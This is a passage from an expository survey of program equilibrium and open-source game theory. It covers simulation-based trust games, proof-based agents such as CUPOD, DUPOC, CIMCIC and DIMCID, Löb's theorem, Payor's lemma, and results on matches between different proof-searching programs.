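Without the last row, Alice walks out and both get 0. With it, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise. They can't settle on simulation and cooperation every time, because Alice would be tempted to save the $7,000 and trust blindly, and Bobble would then be tempted to defect. In the equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, which makes Alice indifferent between trusting and simulating. Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise. Bobble then gains $25,000 on average whether defecting ($150,000 × 1/6) or cooperating, and Alice gains $16,250 on average.

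In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six whatever the price, because her rate depends only on what Bobble could gain by defecting. If the price falls from $7,000 to $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. Above $20,000, Alice does better to walk out. Walking out is also an equilibrium at lower prices, because Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation if she expects Bobble to defect almost every time.

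The same ability can ruin a partnership that would otherwise succeed. In another example from the paper, two people can start a business that brings each of them 100. The second partner keeps the profits in an account protected by a random four-letter password. The first partner can try to guess it, which brings 200 if the guess is right and −999 if it is wrong. With 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, guessing is hopeless, so the business goes ahead. But if the first partner can predict the password for a fee of 10, stealing brings 190 instead of 100 and leaves the second partner with −10. The second partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing. The first partner would give up the ability to simulate if there were a credible way to do so.

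These games differ in what would happen if the simulated player had to announce an action publicly. Bobble would announce that it will cooperate, Alice would trust it, and both would gain. The second partner would have to announce the password. Kovařík and colleagues prove a result about games where the best public commitment would be better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game. Apart from certain games with ties, simulation creates an equilibrium in these games that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The result covers games where distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle. When a player needs secrecy, or the two players' interests conflict, simulation may hurt one or both.

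It can even hurt the player who simulates. In the following game, only Row can simulate:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with Left whatever Row does, so Row plays Down and gets 2. If Column expects Row to simulate, Column can choose Right instead, since Row's best response to Right is Up. Column then gets 2 instead of 1, and Row gets 1 instead of 2, even if simulation is free and voluntary.

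### Predicting the odds but not the outcome

In these examples, simulation reveals the exact action, including the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns only the probability of each action. This protects the password, because the first partner learns only that every password is equally likely. But it also removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game.

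In their version, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains it. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn how often it cooperates. Once she has paid, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3%, because she then at least breaks even on average. Bob therefore has no reason to send a more cooperative one. But at that rate Alice's expected gain from trusting is zero, so she can't recover the $2,000, and she refuses the loan without simulating.

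Simulation helps again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose that under partial trust, both players gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. Alice prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2%. At that rate, Bob averages about $29,400 under full trust. If the robot cooperated slightly less often, Alice would switch to partial trust and Bob's average would fall below $12,000. Bob therefore has a reason not to go below 88.2%, which leaves Alice enough profit to pay for the simulation. In the resulting equilibrium, both profit on average, although Bob still occasionally sends a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes skips the simulation and trusts him partially.

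### Simulation compared with proof

GroundedFairBot and FairBot both respond to what an opponent does rather than how its code is written, so an extra space in the code doesn't affect either. Simulation also treats any two programs that act alike the same way, whereas FairBot may cooperate with one and defect against the other if it can prove within its budget that only one of them cooperates. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, while a simulator only has to run it.

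"Robust" is still an informal term. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at a conference found it strange that nobody had defined it as a solution concept, as economists have done for Nash equilibrium and its refinements. The arguments for robustness therefore rely on examples such as the extra space rather than a theorem about which deviations an equilibrium should survive.

Simulation usually takes less computation than an unguided search for a proof, since the average chain contains only 1/ε programs. But a hundred runs of a large program may take a long time, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticises GroundedFairBot for this. Checking a published proof may well be faster. A simulator also runs forever if its opponent does, while FairBot with a proof budget always stops.

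An agent that simulates its opponent, such as GroundedFairBot, can cooperate with one that searches for proofs, such as FairBot. If FairBot finds a proof that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and GroundedFairBot then cooperates whether it acts at once or copies FairBot. A proof of GroundedFairBot's cooperation would therefore make that cooperation true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot defects against GroundedFairBot because it also checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

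## Trust by default against trust on proof, 2022

FairBot with a proof budget defects when its search finds nothing. A designer could just as easily make cooperation the fallback and have the program search for grounds to defect. Critch and colleagues call this design CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") and compare it with FairBot_k, which they call DUPOC. CUPOD works as follows:

```
CUPOD_k(opponent's code):
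    check every text of at most k characters
    if one proves "the opponent defects against CUPOD_k":  return D
    otherwise:                                             return C
```

CUPOD_k is like a supplier that ships goods on credit unless it can prove that the customer won't pay, while DUPOC_k is like one that ships only if it can prove that the customer will.

The budget *k* can change what either program does. CUPOD_10 cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. With a budget of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write that proof by hand.

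Whatever the budget, CUPOD never exploits its opponent. It defects only after finding a proof that the opponent defects, and since the proof system is sound, the opponent really does defect. With C and D swapped, the same argument shows that no opponent ever exploits DUPOC. This leaves each design with three possible payoffs:

| | Both cooperate | Only the opponent cooperates | Only the opponent defects | Both defect |
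|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CUPOD gets** | 2 | never happens | −1 | 0 |
| **DUPOC gets** | 2 | 3 | never happens | 0 |

A larger budget doesn't protect CUPOD from the −1. A designer who knows *k* can submit this program:

```
EvasiveBot_k(opponent's code):
    check every text of at most k characters
    if one proves "EvasiveBot_k defects against the opponent":  return C
    otherwise:                                                  return D
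```

If EvasiveBot_k found a proof that it defects against CUPOD_k, it would cooperate, making the proven statement false. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so EvasiveBot_k finds no such proof and defects. CUPOD_k searches for the same proof, also fails to find it, and cooperates, so EvasiveBot_k's designer gets a payoff of 3.

Even so, CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC, and Critch and colleagues report that many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

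### Three arguments that the search must fail

When CUPOD_k plays against a copy of itself, each program searches for a proof that the other defects. The copies always act alike, so each will defect only if it first finds a proof that it will defect. Critch and colleagues describe three common ways of thinking about this circularity.

You can't work out what two copies of CUPOD_k do by starting from smaller budgets, as you might solve a repeated game from its last round, because CUPOD_k's action doesn't depend on what any CUPOD with a smaller budget does. If no short proof can settle what the copies do, both presumably cooperate by default.

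Another argument is that both outcomes look consistent. The copies might defect because there is a proof that they do, or cooperate because there isn't one. But the programs are deterministic and always halt, so only one of these can happen. If no short proof settles which, the copies again cooperate by default.

Most people reason step by step. They argue that to defect, CUPOD_k must prove that its copy defects, which means proving that the copy proves that CUPOD_k defects, and so on. Such a proof would be infinitely long, so it couldn't fit into *k* characters.

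All three arguments predict that two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect. In Critch and colleagues' informal poll of computer scientists, about 95% predicted that two DUPOCs would defect, and the reason they gave most often was the infinite chain.

### Why the search succeeds

With a large enough budget, two CUPODs defect and two DUPOCs cooperate. The proof uses the bounded version of Löb's theorem from Critch (2016).

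The argument given earlier for two copies of FairBot_k also applies to DUPOC, and it applies to CUPOD with "defects" in place of "cooperates". If there is a proof of at most *k* characters that CUPOD_k defects against its copy, CUPOD_k finds it and defects. The theorem therefore applies, and the copies defect once *k* is large enough.

The infinite-chain argument assumes that a proof about the copy has to reproduce the copy's whole search. Löb's self-referring sentence makes that unnecessary. The other two arguments use the failure of one way of finding a short proof as evidence that no short proof exists.

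Two copies with large budgets take whichever action their code makes conditional on a proof, regardless of the payoffs. For CUPOD, that action is defection.

### More scrutiny, less cooperation

With a tiny budget neither program can prove anything, so each takes its default action. The payoffs for two copies are:

| | Tiny budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Two CUPODs** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Two DUPOCs** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

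Two CUPODs therefore cooperate only while their budgets are too small for them to examine each other closely. With larger budgets, each can find the proof that both will defect, though it finds nothing else to discredit the other.

Both agents must be capable verifiers to produce this result. CUPOD_10 cooperates with everyone, and a CUPOD with a large budget never defects against a cooperator, so the two get 2 each. Between DUPOCs, one weak verifier has the opposite effect. DUPOC_10 defects against everyone, so its more capable partner defects too.

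Critch and colleagues pose their puzzle with a budget of a trillion characters, but nobody has shown whether that is enough for the theorem to apply.

Two CUPODs are not a program equilibrium at any budget. If they cooperate, either designer can raise their own payoff from 2 to 3 by submitting EvasiveBot instead. If they defect, either designer can do better by submitting CooperateBot. CUPOD can't prove the false claim that CooperateBot defects, so it cooperates and both designers get 2. Two DUPOCs that cooperate are an equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note.

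### Programs that act at random

These results might seem to depend on the rigidity of logic. Critch and colleagues answer this worry with a version of DUPOC that randomises:

```
PDUPOC_k,q(opponent's code):
    check every text of at most k characters
    if one proves "the opponent cooperates with probability at least q":
        return C with probability q, otherwise D
    otherwise:  return D
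```

They prove that if *k* is large and *q* is at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. The proof uses Löb's theorem as before, but applies it to the statement that the program cooperates with its copy with probability at least *q*. Each copy then defects with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that at least one defects is at most 2(1 − *q*). For *q* = 0.95, both cooperate at least 90% of the time, or 90.25% (*q*²) if the copies randomise independently.

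On the payoffs used here, each designer averages 3*q* − *q* = 2*q*, which is 1.9 when *q* is 0.95. A designer who switches to a program that cooperates less often than *q* gets at most 0, because no sound proof could show that it cooperates often enough, and without that proof the other program defects. Switching to one that cooperates more often than *q* only lowers that designer's payoff. Two copies of the original program are therefore a program equilibrium.

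Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions which see each other imperfectly might reach the same result through probabilistic knowledge. The theorem offers limited support for this, because only the programs' actions are random. Each program still reads the other's exact code and can prove with certainty how probable the other's actions are. The theorem doesn't cover an institution that is only 95% confident in its reading of a partner.

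### What DUPOC rewards

Critch and colleagues recommend DUPOC for four properties. It shares three with FairBot_k: it is unexploitable, it cooperates with every G-fair program, and it rewards only *legible* cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify within its budget.

Their fourth property concerns how the opponent treats others. G-fair programs reward legible cooperation, so DUPOC gives designers a reason to reward it too. This incentive is limited because DUPOC examines only how an opponent acts towards DUPOC, so a program that cooperates openly with DUPOC and defects against everyone else gets the same payoff of 2. Critch and colleagues imagine that DUPOCs could have a powerful effect on any population that contains them, but leave open the question of what conditions this would require.

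Demanding legibility can also harm well-meaning institutions. A DUPOC-like partner could not tell a well-meaning charity with chaotic records from a fraud, so it would defect against the charity and get a payoff of 3.

### The cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues turn the DUPOC theorem into a document that two institutions might sign. They assume that each institution has already adopted policies, a culture and personnel that will make it cooperate once it knows the other will. Representatives of each have inspected the other and attached their records. The "cooperative affidavit" then argues:

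1. The document and its records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read and understand it, so they can tell that the other will cooperate.
3. Each institution cooperates on concluding that the other will.
4. Therefore both will cooperate.

The argument is circular, but the theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid. The affidavit only triggers policies that the institutions already have. It isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement. Most of the effort therefore goes into adopting those policies and letting the other side inspect them.

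Point 3 is hard for a real institution to satisfy. Once the affidavit has convinced everyone, each side knows that the other will cooperate, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. DUPOC's code prevents it from doing so. A board of directors would have to keep to its policy while knowing that it could gain by defecting, and the other board would have to be justified in believing that it would keep to it.

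The inspection records must also be accurate. DUPOC is unexploitable only because its proof system never proves anything false, and that protection is lost if the other side fools the inspector.

The bounded theorem requires agents that can refer to their own chains of reasoning and to the resources needed to produce them. Critch and colleagues regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, so they have some reason to expect their results to carry over to agents that don't use formal logic.

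However, people who can follow an argument may not find it on their own. The people in the informal poll understood DUPOC's rule and had time to discuss it, and nearly all concluded that the search would fail. The staff of two DUPOC-like institutions would probably conclude the same about each other and then defect. For them to cooperate, someone has to write the affidavit and persuade both sides that its circular argument holds.

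### Changing the rule before opening up

Critch and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that institutions about to reveal their inner workings, deliberately or not, should consider moving from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies first. Otherwise, two institutions that have cooperated mainly because they didn't understand each other may start to defect once they believe they understand each other.

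Suppose two electricity grid operators each send the other power in a shortage unless they are certain that the other would refuse. They then exchange control-room manuals. By analogy with CUPOD, each could conclude that both will refuse, and refuse for that reason.

Mutual defection of this kind seems less likely between people than between programs. CUPOD_k checks every text up to its length limit, so it will find the proof of mutual defection. People choose which arguments to pursue, and neither operator has any interest in arguing that both will defect or in believing such an argument. The danger is greater in an institution with a department whose job is to look for reasons not to trust its partners.

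The stricter rule and the disclosure should take effect together, which isn't possible if the disclosure comes through a leak. Two DUPOC-like institutions defect if they can't yet inspect each other, as two DUPOCs with a tiny budget do. If the grid operators adopted the stricter rule a year before exchanging manuals, they would lose a year of the cooperation that the old rule had sustained. Both institutions also have to make the change. If only one does, a DUPOC faces a CUPOD, and neither theorem covers that match.

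The advice applies to institutions that will soon be able to verify a great deal about each other, so it is not a general argument for suspicion.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Critch and colleagues describe each of these results as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the agents bring about an outcome because they have verified that it will happen. They cite a story that the logician Raymond Smullyan used to illustrate Löb's theorem, about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. If the patient can prove that believing in the cure would make it work, the patient can prove that it will work.

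The paper connects this to research on stereotypes, international conflict, and how teachers' expectations affect their pupils' performance. The economic literature is especially large, and includes models in which a currency collapses because traders expect it to. According to Critch and colleagues, such models usually involve repeated interaction, or assume an equilibrium without specifying how the players learn each other's strategies. Readable rules let players learn those strategies directly, and they work in a single round.

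The comparison with currency crises is imperfect. A trader who expects a currency to fall can profit by selling it, so the belief changes which action is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection has the higher payoff whatever a player believes, and beliefs affect whether a player cooperates only through that player's own rule. A currency panic also needs a trigger, whereas two CUPODs can each conclude from their code alone that the other will defect.

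Such a prophecy would be hard to recognise in practice. Critch and colleagues quote the economist Paul Krugman, who warned in 1996 that one can seldom tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future made inevitable. If the grid operators stopped helping each other after exchanging manuals, an outsider might suspect a self-fulfilling prophecy, but one operator might have found something alarming in the other's manual. The paper doesn't identify a pair of real institutions that defected against each other in the way two CUPODs do.

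### What Nash equilibrium already assumes

The economist Hervé Moulin described Nash equilibria as self-fulfilling prophecies, because if all players guess the same equilibrium, their guesses about each other come true. Critch and colleagues ask how the players come to make the same guess. The usual answer is that if a mediator recommends an equilibrium, no player has a reason to depart from it as long as the others comply.

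That answer depends on what each player expects of the other. Row may suspect that Column will choose something safer and adjust, Column may anticipate the adjustment, and further discussion may change both plans again. The process may never settle, or it may settle on something other than the recommended equilibrium. One could instead define the equilibrium as wherever the discussion ends. Either way, the players must finish with a good understanding of each other, and Critch and colleagues ask why they shouldn't use that understanding to adopt and reveal DUPOC-like rules, which would bring them 2 each instead of 0.

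In a Nash equilibrium, Row needs to know only what Column will do. For a conditional rule to deter defection, Column must also know what Row *would have done* had Column chosen another rule. Agents can have the first kind of knowledge without the second. For example, two drivers can agree by phone to keep to the left without learning anything about how the other makes decisions. The researchers claim only that transparency sufficient for the first kind would often allow the second, which is more plausible for software than for people.

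### A plainer proof

The proof of Löb's theorem is valid, but Critch and colleagues found it unsatisfying because its self-referring sentence is hard to relate to anything the agents do. They asked whether a proof that refers to itself could replace it. Such a proof would start from the assumption □C → C, where □ means "the system proves", and derive the statement C. It would run roughly, "This is a proof of C, so C is provable, so by the assumption C is true." The affidavit has the same structure. The opening step is difficult because a proof can't contain a complete check of itself without being longer than itself. It would need some form of compression, like the stored half of Howard's BASIC program.

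Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) takes a different approach, using a lemma by James Payor. Let *x* be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". The lemma is that if the system proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it proves *x*. A follow-up post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), explains each step in words. It defines a group as trustworthy if □*x* → *x* holds, that is, if verifying that the group will cooperate would ensure that it does.

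| | The system proves | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | By assumption, it cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. |
| 4 | □*x* → *x* | From 2 and 3, it is trustworthy. |
| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | From 4, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
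| 6 | *x* | From 3 and 5, it cooperates. |

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic in this proof, compared with about 18 in one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The shorter proof doesn't have to first construct a sentence that refers to its own provability, because the agents' rule already has the necessary structure.

The post applies the lemma to three agents, which may use different proof systems as long as each extends Peano Arithmetic. Each agent cooperates if it proves "if all three of us proved that everyone cooperates, then everyone would cooperate". Together the three rules satisfy line 3, so everyone cooperates. The condition resembles a pledge to fund a project if enough others pledge too.

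One commenter objected that such an agent would also cooperate if it proved that no proof of cooperation existed, since an implication with a false first half counts as true. Cooperating then would be reckless, but the case never arises, because a consistent system that proved some statement unprovable would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Payor's lemma doesn't supply the proof that Critch and colleagues asked for. It is a separate result with a different assumption, which DUPOC's code doesn't directly satisfy. The code gives line 4, that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, and the natural way to get from there to line 3 is to use Löb's theorem itself.

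For programs with unlimited proof searches, the new rule produces the same behaviour as FairBot's. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) studies a two-player version that cooperates exactly when it proves "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If A means "the program cooperates" and B means "the opponent cooperates", then A holds exactly when □(□A → B) does. When the program cooperates, it has found a proof of □A → B. The system can verify that this happened, so it can prove □A and therefore B. Conversely, any proof of B is also a proof of □A → B, so the program cooperates. It therefore cooperates exactly when its opponent provably does, which is FairBot's rule. A comment under Critch's 2023 post had already given this argument, and a July 2026 sequel to the Kripke-frames post is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

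The advantage of Payor's version is that its reasoning is easier to follow. In the Kripke-frames post, ruling out defection takes two levels of possible worlds for Payor's version and four for Löb's. In a comment on *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor conceded that his core mechanism resembles Löb's theorem, and he used the same method to prove that theorem.

His post also describes a simpler arrangement for groups. Everyone relies on one trusted process, which acts only after verifying that its action will make them all cooperate. This spares the members most of the checking, but Payor warns that the arrangement is open to manipulation if the process verifies carelessly.

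Real programs need a version that limits proof length. In the comments on his 2023 post, Critch conjectured one that combines short, medium and long proofs, but he had not worked out the calculations. The theorems about CUPOD and DUPOC still rest on the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

Payor's lemma may be more useful than Löb's theorem where knowledge is uncertain. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes that Löb's theorem makes trusting a belief equivalent to holding it, which fails for probabilities. For example, a firm may consider its forecasts of a partner's conduct very reliable and still forecast that the partner will defect. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proves a version of the lemma for probabilities, although its author hadn't yet confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) derives cooperation among agents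 that act when their confidence passes a threshold. It assumes that each agent can reason about its own beliefs with arbitrary precision, which is unrealistic for most boards of directors.

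## Unlike institutions face to face, 2022 to 2026

The theorems about CUPOD and DUPOC cover matches between copies of the same program, but two real institutions seldom follow exactly the same rule. Matches between different programs are harder to work out, because one program's search may succeed while the other's fails. Critch and colleagues settled a few of these matches in 2022 and listed others among ten open problems. In a November 2026 preprint, Duclaux and colleagues settled two of the open matches, traced a third to an unsolved problem in logic, and showed that one of the 2022 examples was wrong.

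### Rules about the effect of one's own move

DUPOC cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate. A designer might settle for less, namely a proof that the opponent will cooperate *if the program itself does*. Critch and colleagues call this design CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"):

```
CIMCIC_k(opponent's code):
    check every text of at most k characters
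    if one proves "if CIMCIC_k cooperates, the opponent cooperates":  return C
    otherwise:                                                        return D
```

CIMCIC is unexploitable. It cooperates only when it has proved that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent does too.

Two CIMCICs with a large enough budget cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's and nothing in their code gets them started. Suppose there is a short proof that both cooperate. Adding a few characters, say *c* of them, turns it into a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, its copy cooperates", because an implication is true whenever its second half is true. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. A short proof of mutual cooperation would therefore make mutual cooperation happen, which is what the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires to show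 that they cooperate. Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to proofs of at most *k*/2 characters and to budgets above 2*c*, to leave room for the extra *c* characters.

CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC, just as its version without a proof budget cooperates with FairBot. The argument is the same as for two CIMCICs, since a short proof that both cooperate leads in a few steps to the statement each program must prove before cooperating.

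A designer who is mainly worried about exploitation might write a different rule, which cooperates by default but defects on learning that the opponent would take advantage. Critch and colleagues call it DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection"):

```
DIMCID_k(opponent's code):
    check every text of at most k characters
    if one proves "if DIMCID_k cooperates, the opponent defects":  return D
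    otherwise:                                                     return C
```

They proved that, with a large budget, DIMCID and its opponent both defect when DIMCID plays CUPOD or a copy of itself. The proof is the same as the one for CIMCIC, with mutual defection in place of mutual cooperation. In an exercise they marked as easy, DIMCID meets CooperateBot, and their answer was that both cooperate. This seems obvious, since CooperateBot never defects and DIMCID therefore has no defection to pre-empt.

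### A precaution that always defects

The answer to that exercise is wrong. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, once its budget is large enough, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

The trouble comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where an implication counts as true whenever its first half is false. "If DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is therefore true if DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. Let *p* be the statement "DIMCID_k defects against this opponent" and *q* the statement "this opponent defects against DIMCID_k". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not *p*, then *q*", which is equivalent to "*p* or *q*". The argument then runs:

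1. Suppose there is a short proof of *p*.
2. A few more characters turn it into a proof of "*p* or *q*".
3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, so *p* is true.

The proof system can verify these steps from DIMCID's code, so it proves that if *p* has a short proof, then *p* is true. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that the system proves *p* for every sufficiently large *k*. The opponent's behaviour appears only in *q*, which the argument never uses.

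DIMCID therefore gets 3 against CooperateBot, as DefectBot does. This also settles the sixth open problem on the 2022 list, which was to determine what happens when DUPOC plays DIMCID. Both defect, because no sound system can prove that DIMCID cooperates.

CIMCIC also uses an implication that would be true if it defected. But a proof that CIMCIC defects would cause it to cooperate, which would make the proven statement false, so a sound system contains no such proof. A proof that DIMCID defects, however, causes it to defect, so the proven statement is true.

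A board of directors would probably not make this mistake. When its members ask whether a partner would betray them if they cooperated, they won't accept "we aren't going to cooperate" as a reason to answer yes. They are asking what *would* happen, which an implication in formal logic doesn't express. The result matters more to someone who writes such a clause into software, because the program will accept any valid proof.

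DIMDID ("Defect If My Defection Implies Defection") avoids the problem with a small change to the clause. It defects if it proves "if I defect, my opponent defects". It cooperates with CooperateBot, because defecting would mean it had proved that CooperateBot defects too, and it can't prove something false. It defects against DefectBot. But two copies of DIMDID defect against each other, just as two CUPODs do.

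### The strict rule against the lenient rule

The third open problem on the 2022 list is what DUPOC and CUPOD do when they play each other. DUPOC is unexploitable, so it can't cooperate while CUPOD defects. For both to cooperate, DUPOC would have to prove that CUPOD cooperates, which means proving that CUPOD's search finds no proof of defection. For both to defect, CUPOD would have to prove that DUPOC's search finds no proof of cooperation. If neither can prove this about the other, each takes its default action, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome but couldn't prove it.

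They considered an argument from symmetry, but it has a gap. Swapping C and D everywhere in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD's code, so one would expect the two programs to take opposite actions. Since DUPOC can't be exploited, it would have to be the one that defects. The gap is that both programs call the same proof checker, which the swap leaves unchanged. Suppose the proof system represents C by 0 and D by 1. Swapping them turns the true statement 0 + 1 = 1 into the false statement 1 + 0 = 0. Swapping C and D in a valid proof may therefore make it invalid, so one program might find a proof where the other finds none.

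Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a proof system, S, that treats the two actions alike. S consists of Peano Arithmetic, two new symbols that stand for the actions, and an axiom that one of these symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. S includes this axiom in both orders. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

If we swap the two action symbols throughout any valid proof in S, we get a valid proof of the swapped statement that is exactly as long as the original. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain these symbols, so they stay the same. The new axiom turns into its other version, which is also an axiom. The logical steps remain valid because they don't depend on which symbol occurs where. Duclaux and colleagues call this operation *transposition*.

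S can refer to a program only by its code number, and an ordinary number stays the same when the action symbols are swapped. A statement about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC after the swap, when it should be about CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the action symbols. The expression gives DUPOC's number with the symbols in one order and CUPOD's with the order reversed.

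This is enough to settle the match:

1. DUPOC_k searches for a proof of "CUPOD_k cooperates with DUPOC_k".
2. CUPOD_k searches for a proof of "DUPOC_k defects against CUPOD_k".
3. Transposition turns each of these statements into the other, so either both have a proof within the budget or neither does.
4. If both had one, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC would then have proved that CUPOD cooperates, which would be false, and S proves nothing false.
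5. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC defects and gets 3, and CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, so it holds for every budget *k*, not only large ones. It also applies to other mirror-image pairs, such as CIMCIC and DIMDID, which therefore take opposite actions when they meet. CIMCIC is unexploitable, so it defects and DIMDID cooperates.

DUPOC doesn't find a proof that CUPOD will cooperate, even though the argument takes only five lines, because the fourth line relies on S never proving anything false, and S can't prove that about itself. For any particular *k*, S can still prove that CUPOD_k cooperates by a very long finite check. The theorem implies that every such proof is longer than *k* symbols, so DUPOC gets its 3 without establishing that CUPOD would cooperate.

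If two designers have to choose between these rules, and both programs have the same large budget, their payoffs in S are:

| | CUPOD | DUPOC |
|---|---|---|
| **CUPOD** | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| **DUPOC** | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |

A designer gets 3 more by submitting DUPOC than by submitting CUPOD, whatever the other designer submits. DUPOC therefore strictly dominates CUPOD, just as defection dominates cooperation in the base game, but here both designers do well when both submit DUPOC.

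The table strengthens the advice of Critch and colleagues that institutions should move to DUPOC-like rules before they open up to each other, and it shows what happens to an institution that moves late. If one of two electricity grid operators adopted the strict rule and the other kept the lenient one, then by analogy the lenient operator would keep sending power in a shortage and get none in return. The strict operator wouldn't need to be hostile, since it would have helped a partner whose cooperation it could verify.

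The proof covers only the system S. Critch and colleagues had left their proof system unspecified, apart from some efficiency requirements. In a system that writes the actions as 0 and 1, or that has a shorter symbol for one of them, the two searches need not succeed or fail together, so this argument doesn't rule out mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The theorem therefore allows the outcome to depend on notation, though that would be surprising. The budgets must also be equal, because DUPOC_k is the mirror image only of the CUPOD with the same budget, CUPOD_k.

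The DIMCID result is less sensitive to these choices. Its proof uses only the bounded Löb theorem, so the result holds in any system where that theorem holds.

### The cost of proving that a search fails

Most pairs of different programs aren't mirror images, so transposition doesn't settle them. In several of the remaining matches, a program can cooperate only if it proves that another program's search for a proof will fail. The search's failure doesn't give the first program that proof, nor does it disprove the statement that the other program failed to prove.

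One might expect such a proof to be easy. The search is finite, so S can always confirm its failure by going through every text. But the confirmation may be longer than anything the search itself looked at. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that acts against its own prediction, much as EvasiveBot does:

```
AntiBot_k(opponent's code):
    check every text of at most k characters
    if one proves "AntiBot_k defects against AntiBot_k":  return C
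    otherwise:                                            return D
```

Proving that a search fails, and what the program then does, can take more characters than the search's own budget. Suppose AntiBot_k, whose budget is *k* characters, plays a copy of itself. If it found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate and the proof would be false, so the search fails and it defects. The search checks every text of at most *k* characters, so any proof that AntiBot_k defects must be longer than that.

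This can prevent mutual cooperation even with a partner that would cooperate. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC's text is different, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates with it. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove within *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search, with the same budget, fails. If that proof fits within *k* symbols, both programs cooperate and get 2. Otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

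### The bounded consistency problem

Whether such proofs fit depends on the length of S's shortest proof of Con(*n*), the statement "no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction". S can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(*n*) for any particular *n*, because that is a finite check.

Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák proved a lower limit of *n* raised to some small positive power. If the power were 1/2, for example, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least about a thousand symbols. This leaves a wide gap, and as far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has determined whether a proof of about *n* symbols exists. They call this question the *bounded consistency problem*.

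An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if S had a contradiction short enough to fit within the budget, practically every search would succeed. A proof that some search fails therefore also shows that S has no contradiction of about that length. In the undecided matches, if a program found the proof it needs within *k* symbols, S would have a proof of Con(*n*) only slightly longer than *k* symbols, for *n* only slightly below *k*.

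If proofs of Con(*n*) must be much longer than *n*, all these searches fail and the programs take their default actions. The opposite result might not settle the matches, since each search needs its own proof to fit within exactly *k* symbols. While the problem remains open, Duclaux and colleagues list these matches as if the searches fail, and they repeat their main calculations assuming the searches succeed.

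### What PrudentBot loses with a budget

PrudentBot, the most important program that the problem affects, cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked in their ninth problem whether a version with a proof budget exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one, which must find both proofs within *k* symbols.

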